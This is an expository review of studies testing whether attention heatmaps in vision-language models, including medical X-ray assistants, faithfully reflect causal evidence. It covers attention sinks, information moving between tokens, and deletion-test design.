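In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared medical assistants' heatmaps with causal maps and with regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. They tested the original MedGemma-4B and two versions fine-tuned to answer paraphrased questions more consistently. Fine-tuning adapted only layers 15–19 in the "targeted" version and all 34 layers in the "full" version. They also tested LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B.

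To make a causal map, they covered each of the 256 patches of an X-ray with grey, one at a time, and recorded how much the model's margin in favour of its answer fell:

$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patch } (r,c) \text{ hidden}}$$

They used a coarser grid of 64 cells for Qwen3-VL. The table gives the average rank correlation (ρ) between raw attention and the causal map on PadChest, and the share of each map inside the radiologists' boxes:

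| Model | ρ | Causal map in box | Attention in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, targeted | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, full | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

A faithful attention map should give a clearly positive ρ. Only LLaVA-RAD has a positive ρ, and that model hardly uses the image. The negative values are small. On a single image, the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 256 patches would often be 0.06 or more in either direction. But the average for the original MedGemma covers 474 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.121 to −0.075, so sampling error does not explain the negative sign.

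Other attribution methods did no better. This comparison ignores whether hiding a patch raised or lowered the margin and uses only the size of the change:

| Method | Original | Targeted | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 | −0.202 | −0.253 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 | −0.178 | −0.238 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | −0.243 | −0.189 | −0.258 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 | −0.208 | −0.281 |
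| Winsor-CAM | −0.059 | +0.052 | +0.040 |
| RISE | +0.010 | +0.009 | +0.009 |

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the heatmaps are "reassuring but not faithful". They attribute the failure to the maps because two conventional X-ray classifiers pass the same protocol, but this second conclusion is hard to defend.

### What the controls show

On CheXlocalize, a set of 643 cases with expert outlines, the best assistant map puts only 21.4% of its total inside the outline, but the Grad-CAM map of DenseNet, one of the two classifiers, does slightly worse at 20.9%. The DenseNet map's highest point falls inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 42.9% for raw attention in the fully fine-tuned MedGemma. On this measure, DenseNet beats a shuffled control by 12.5 percentage points, while gradient-weighted attention in one version of MedGemma beats the control by 17.1.

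The insertion curves don't clearly separate DenseNet from the assistants either. DenseNet's gain of 0.024 over a random map is statistically clear, but it equals the audit's upper bound for the assistants' effects.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report no correlation between either classifier's map and a causal map. The classifiers pass the location and insertion tests, but the audit has no example of a map that passes the correlation test, which produced its main result.

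The box results are also less clear than they look. The original MedGemma's attention scored lower on the true boxes than on shifted ones, but the confidence interval for the true boxes (0.031 to 0.044) includes the shifted boxes' 0.042. Attention therefore did not beat this control, but it was not measurably worse either. A flat map would also have been a useful control. The audit describes Qwen3-VL's attention as nearly uniform, so the 19.8% of it that falls in the boxes may mostly reflect how much of the image they cover. If so, MedGemma's causal map puts less weight in the boxes than a flat map would.

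### How good the yardstick is

Causal maps can also contain measurement error. Hiding one patch of 256 often changes the output scores so little that rounding can distort the result. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format in which values between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. If the scores fall in that range, a real change of 0.03 may be recorded as zero or as 0.125.

One way to measure this noise is to make the causal map twice, for example with the grid shifted by half a patch, and correlate the two results. If *c* is that correlation and *a* is the equivalent for the attribution map, then roughly

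$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{a \, c}$$

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.25, even a perfect map would score only 0.5. The audit found no positive ρ for any fill it tried, but it doesn't report how well the causal maps from different fills agree. Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero, so it can explain why ρ is small but not why it is consistently negative.

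RISE also hides regions, yet its maps are unrelated to the single-patch maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond to random masking, which leaves the RISE maps nearly uniform. They used 320 masks per map and found the same with up to 1,500, still fewer than the 4,000 or more that RISE usually needs. Whatever the cause, two ways of hiding regions give different results about which regions matter, so a mismatch with one of them is limited evidence against a heatmap.

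Hiding single patches can also miss large findings, which may have happened on MedGround-Bench. A heatmap that correctly marks an enlarged heart would then look wrong. Hiding the whole box avoids this problem. For CheXagent, an assistant built for chest X-rays, the audit compared hiding the box with hiding a random region of the same size. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, hiding the box lowered the margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random region when both were greyed out, and by 0.692 more when both were blurred. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.038, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

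### Which claims survive

The claim that these heatmaps do not track the effect of hiding single patches is well supported. On VinDr-CXR, the three versions of MedGemma had correlations of +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053, which are about as far from useful agreement as the negative correlations on PadChest. Attention anti-correlates with causal importance for these models on PadChest, but not in general.

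The advice not to judge a heatmap by eye also still holds, although some of the maps did not look plausible in the first place. The highest point of LLaVA-RAD's attention fell inside the expert outline in 0.2% of cases, and Qwen3-VL's never did. The advice matters most for the fine-tuned MedGemma, whose maps hit the outline fairly often.

The audit doesn't show that assistants do worse than classifiers on the causal test. It also doesn't show why the heatmaps fail, since several different mechanisms could produce the same low correlation.

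### Attention sinks

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that the attention sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B are the same irrelevant patches whether the model is processing "knife" or "cup". In the internal vectors of these tokens, two of the 4,096 coordinates have extreme values, and the same two are extreme in the token that marks the beginning of the text. This gives a way to identify sinks without looking at attention:

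$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}} \geq 20$$

Here *x* is the token's internal vector and *D* its length. Other base models have different sink coordinates.

Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks and tested the model on POPE's questions about whether an object is present. Performance hardly changed, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it significantly. A high attention weight therefore doesn't guarantee a large effect. A raw attention map shows only the weight, but a token's contribution to another token is that weight multiplied by a transformed version of its content. For sinks, this product was small.

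Kang and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. Forcing attention weights to zero puts the model in an unusual state, and they chose new random tokens at every layer, whereas sinks mostly persist from layer to layer. Sinks also have some function. When they moved 60% of the attention on sinks to other visual tokens in every attention head, the model stopped producing usable answers and its scores fell to zero. Moving it only in selected heads slightly improved performance.

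A different kind of sink starts in the vision encoder, where a few tokens have unusually large vectors. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B typically has three to five such tokens per image. Each received on average 1.13% of the attention from the answer, compared with 1.27% for a sink that arises in the decoder and 0.15% for an ordinary visual token. Given only the encoder's sinks, the model did well on questions about the image as a whole. Removing these sinks helped on questions about local detail.

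Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, dispute that these tokens carry useful content. When they removed both kinds of sink from the same model's input, its average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8. They also found that the encoder's sinks were almost identical across images, with cosine similarity above 0.99.

The two sets of results are compatible if the sinks summarize information that other tokens also contain. Removing the sinks would then have little effect, and the model could still answer some questions with only the sinks. The similarity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because vectors with a high cosine similarity can still differ in ways that identify the image. For example, if two vectors share one coordinate of 100, and their remaining coordinates are orthogonal and have length 10 in each vector, their cosine similarity is 10,000/10,100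 = 0.99.

An encoder sink is a problem for a region map even when its token is useful. If the token for a patch of bare wall summarizes the whole kitchen, the token may deserve a high score, but the map assigns that score to the wall, which is not the evidence.

Sinks distort some measures much more than others. Suppose a heatmap and a causal map rank *n* patches in the same order, except that the heatmap puts *k* sinks first and the causal map puts them last. Then

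$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6k(n - k)}{n^2 - 1}$$

With 256 patches and five sinks, ρ is still 0.89. It would take about 54 sinks to bring it to zero. A few sinks can dominate a coloured overlay or take much of a map's total weight, but they can't by themselves explain the audit's correlations.

The simplest check is to change the question and see which patches stay bright. This works best layer by layer, because *SAGE* (2026) finds that attention in early and late decoder layers settles on the same regions for every prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. If blocking attention to a patch that stays bright also leaves the target score unchanged, the patch is probably a sink. The tester can then drop such patches from both maps and recompute the correlation.

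### Information in other patches' tokens

A token may also poorly reflect the contents of its patch because the information has moved elsewhere. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, using pairs of scatter plots that differed in a few data points. They ran both plots through a model and copied the internal vectors at the data points' positions from one run into the other. If the answer changed to match the plot the vectors came from, those vectors held the information that decided it.

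This worked every time at the start of the vision encoder in all three models tested (LLaMA-3.2-11B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-14B). It worked less often at deeper layers, while the vectors at other positions kept or increased their influence. Copying the whole layer worked better than copying either group alone, so the answer depended on the two groups together.

Studies of photographs find that much of the information about an object stays in the visual tokens at its position. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced those tokens with an average token, and the model became much worse at identifying the object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a similar replacement in three models. Replacing an object's own tokens did significantly more damage than replacing the same number of tokens chosen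 at random or by their gradients. In this case a plausible region, the object's outline, did better on a causal test than a gradient map.

These results don't rule out some movement of information between tokens. A large object with a familiar shape may remain easy to recognize from its own tokens, while the position of a dot on a chart also depends on the axes. For spatial questions, *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) shrinks or expands the replaced area by one token, which helps show whether information has spread into neighbouring tokens.

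To measure movement directly, a tester can encode the original image and a copy with the region hidden, then mix their tokens. For the kitchen photograph, with invented scores for the two mixtures:

| Tokens at the cup's position | All other visual tokens | Log-probability of "Yes." |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | −0.16 |
| Cup hidden | Original | −0.45 |
| Original | Cup hidden | −0.80 |
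| Cup hidden | Cup hidden | −1.26 |

In this example, changing the other tokens has a larger effect than changing the cup's own tokens, so most of the information about the cup reached the decoder through other positions. If the information had stayed in the cup's own tokens, the second row would be close to −1.26 and the third close to −0.16. For Qwen3-VL, the tester would also have to mix the extra tokens that enter at the first decoder layers.

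Information moves within the decoder too. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5, attention to the image sharpens abruptly at layer 2 and then stays nearly unchanged for about 28 layers. The paper describes a map from a later layer as a stale record of what the model took in much earlier. Blocking attention to the image only from a chosen layer onwards would test this. If the answer doesn't change, the text tokens already held the information needed for it, and attention maps from the blocked layers don't show the evidence behind it.

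### A marked object that seems not to matter

Some attention heads are good at finding whatever the question names. Kang and colleagues identified heads that give most of their image attention to tokens other than sinks, and in their examples these heads marked the skateboard or coat that the question named. Blocking the image in these heads lowered performance on POPE more than blocking it in random heads, so locating the object helps on average, though it may contribute nothing to a particular answer. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* notes that a model can name an object from its surroundings after the object's own information is gone.

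Redundant evidence also produces a plausible map and a small effect when the region is hidden, and it seems to be common. Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are "dead tokens" that carry no image-specific content. Removing them raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of the remaining tokens at random lowered it only to 50.1, although those tokens carried content. On tasks that require locating objects, the loss was larger, from 54.0 to 48.5.

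To tell an unused object from a redundant one, the tester has to hide several pieces of evidence at the same time, such as both cups in the earlier two-cup example. If the score still doesn't change, the answer may depend on something else, such as the saucers.

When a model doesn't use the image at all, removing even the whole picture changes nothing. A correlation like LLaVA-RAD's +0.137 can then mislead, because a heatmap can match the order of effects that are all close to zero. LLaVA-RAD's 99.1% agreement with text-only answers is better evidence that it barely uses the image than the causal map's 0.5% share inside the boxes, which Sadanandan and Behzadan also interpret this way. The share measures where the effect falls, so a model that relies heavily on the edge of the X-ray would get the same figure. The audit also counts Qwen3-VL among the models that use the image, although its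 3.1% share is closer to LLaVA-RAD's than to MedGemma's.

### The right region and the wrong answer

A model can use the correct region but misread it, in which case the answer is wrong but the map may still be faithful. If a model is asked whether an image contains a cup and says "Yes" because it mistakes a bowl for one, a faithful map marks the bowl, and hiding the bowl lowers the score for "Yes".

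Mann and colleagues tested the popular idea that sharply focused attention is a sign of a reliable answer. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each answer, they averaged attention over the heads and answer tokens, and computed how spread out it was:

$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

where *mₛ* is the share of attention on patch *s*. A map with all its weight on one patch has an *H* of 0, and a flat map over 576 patches has an *H* of 6.36. They also counted how many separate areas the brightest part of the map formed.

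Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with answer correctness was −0.012 for *H* and 0.001 for the number of areas, and both confidence intervals include zero. On POPE, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors predicted correctness much better. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, was 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. The two attention measures scored about 0.50 on all three models. A more complex classifier given attention from all 32 of LLaVA's layers reached 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness, but not in a form that a viewer could see.

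These numbers describe the shape of a map but not where its bright spots are. Moving a bright spot from the cup to the window changes neither *H* nor the number of areas, so the study doesn't measure whether models that focus on the *right* region give better answers.

Mann and colleagues' evidence that attention matters causally is also incomplete. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. But they report no comparison with masking random patches, and masking nearly a third of an image would lower accuracy somewhat whichever patches were chosen.

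One example does show correct focus with a wrong answer. Asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma concentrated its attention in a single area (*H* = 0.321) and answered "No", although the correct answer was "Yes". In predictions read from the intermediate layers, "Yes" gained support up to layer 10 but lost to "No" at layer 14.

Tartaglini and colleagues give more systematic evidence. Simple classifiers could read the coordinates of data points from each model's vision encoder with 100% accuracy. But LLaMA-3.2's own accuracy at listing the coordinates fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones. Giving it the correct coordinates substantially improved its answers to questions about the basic plots. The information was present, but the language model did not extract it reliably. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that a classifier's success doesn't prove that the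 model uses the same information, so the classifier result shows only that the picture was encoded well enough.

A tester can identify a misreading by scoring both the model's answer and the correct one. Hiding the region should lower the score of the model's answer. If the correct information can also be read from the vision encoder, the fault probably lies later in the model.

### A plausible map with a flat deletion curve

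Suppose a photograph shows two cups on a laid table. The model answers "Yes" to "Is there a cup on the table?", the map marks the left cup, and deleting the top-ranked 10% of the image hardly changes the target score. A few more altered images separate three of the explanations. The scores below are invented log-probabilities of "Yes.", and each column assumes a different explanation:

| Image | The cups are redundant | The table setting decides | The image is not used |
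|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Left cup hidden | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Both cups hidden | −1.30 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Table setting hidden, cups visible | −0.20 | −1.25 | −0.18 |
| Whole image grey | −1.60 | −1.60 | −0.19 |

The tester should score the fully grey image first. Each of the other three altered images needs controls that hide an equal area elsewhere. With ten controls each, the whole set takes 35 passes, compared with 257 for a causal map of 256 patches.

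If hiding the cups and the table setting separately has no effect, the next step is to hide them together, since either alone may be enough to support the answer. Showing only the left cup on a grey background would be less useful because, as with the strips in *AnswerMap*, the model may recognize a cup that it did not use in the full photograph.

To find sinks, the tester has to check the deletion order. An overlay often smooths the map or clips its highest values, so a viewer may see the cup highlighted while the test begins by deleting a few bright patches in the background. If those patches also rank highest for a different question, such as "Is there a clock on the wall?", the tester should remove them from the ranking and run the curve again. If the curve now falls early, the map ranked the evidence highly, but below the sinks.

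The explanation for a flat curve also depends on whether the test deleted pixels or tokens. Hiding the cup's pixels before the vision encoder runs removes information about the cup from every token, so movement between tokens can't explain the flat curve. If the test replaced the cup's visual tokens after encoding, the information may have survived in other positions. If it did, deleting the pixels would make the score fall.

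A misreading would not normally produce a flat curve, because the wrong answer still depends on the misread region. If the model answers incorrectly, the tester should check that the curve tracks that answer, not the correct one.
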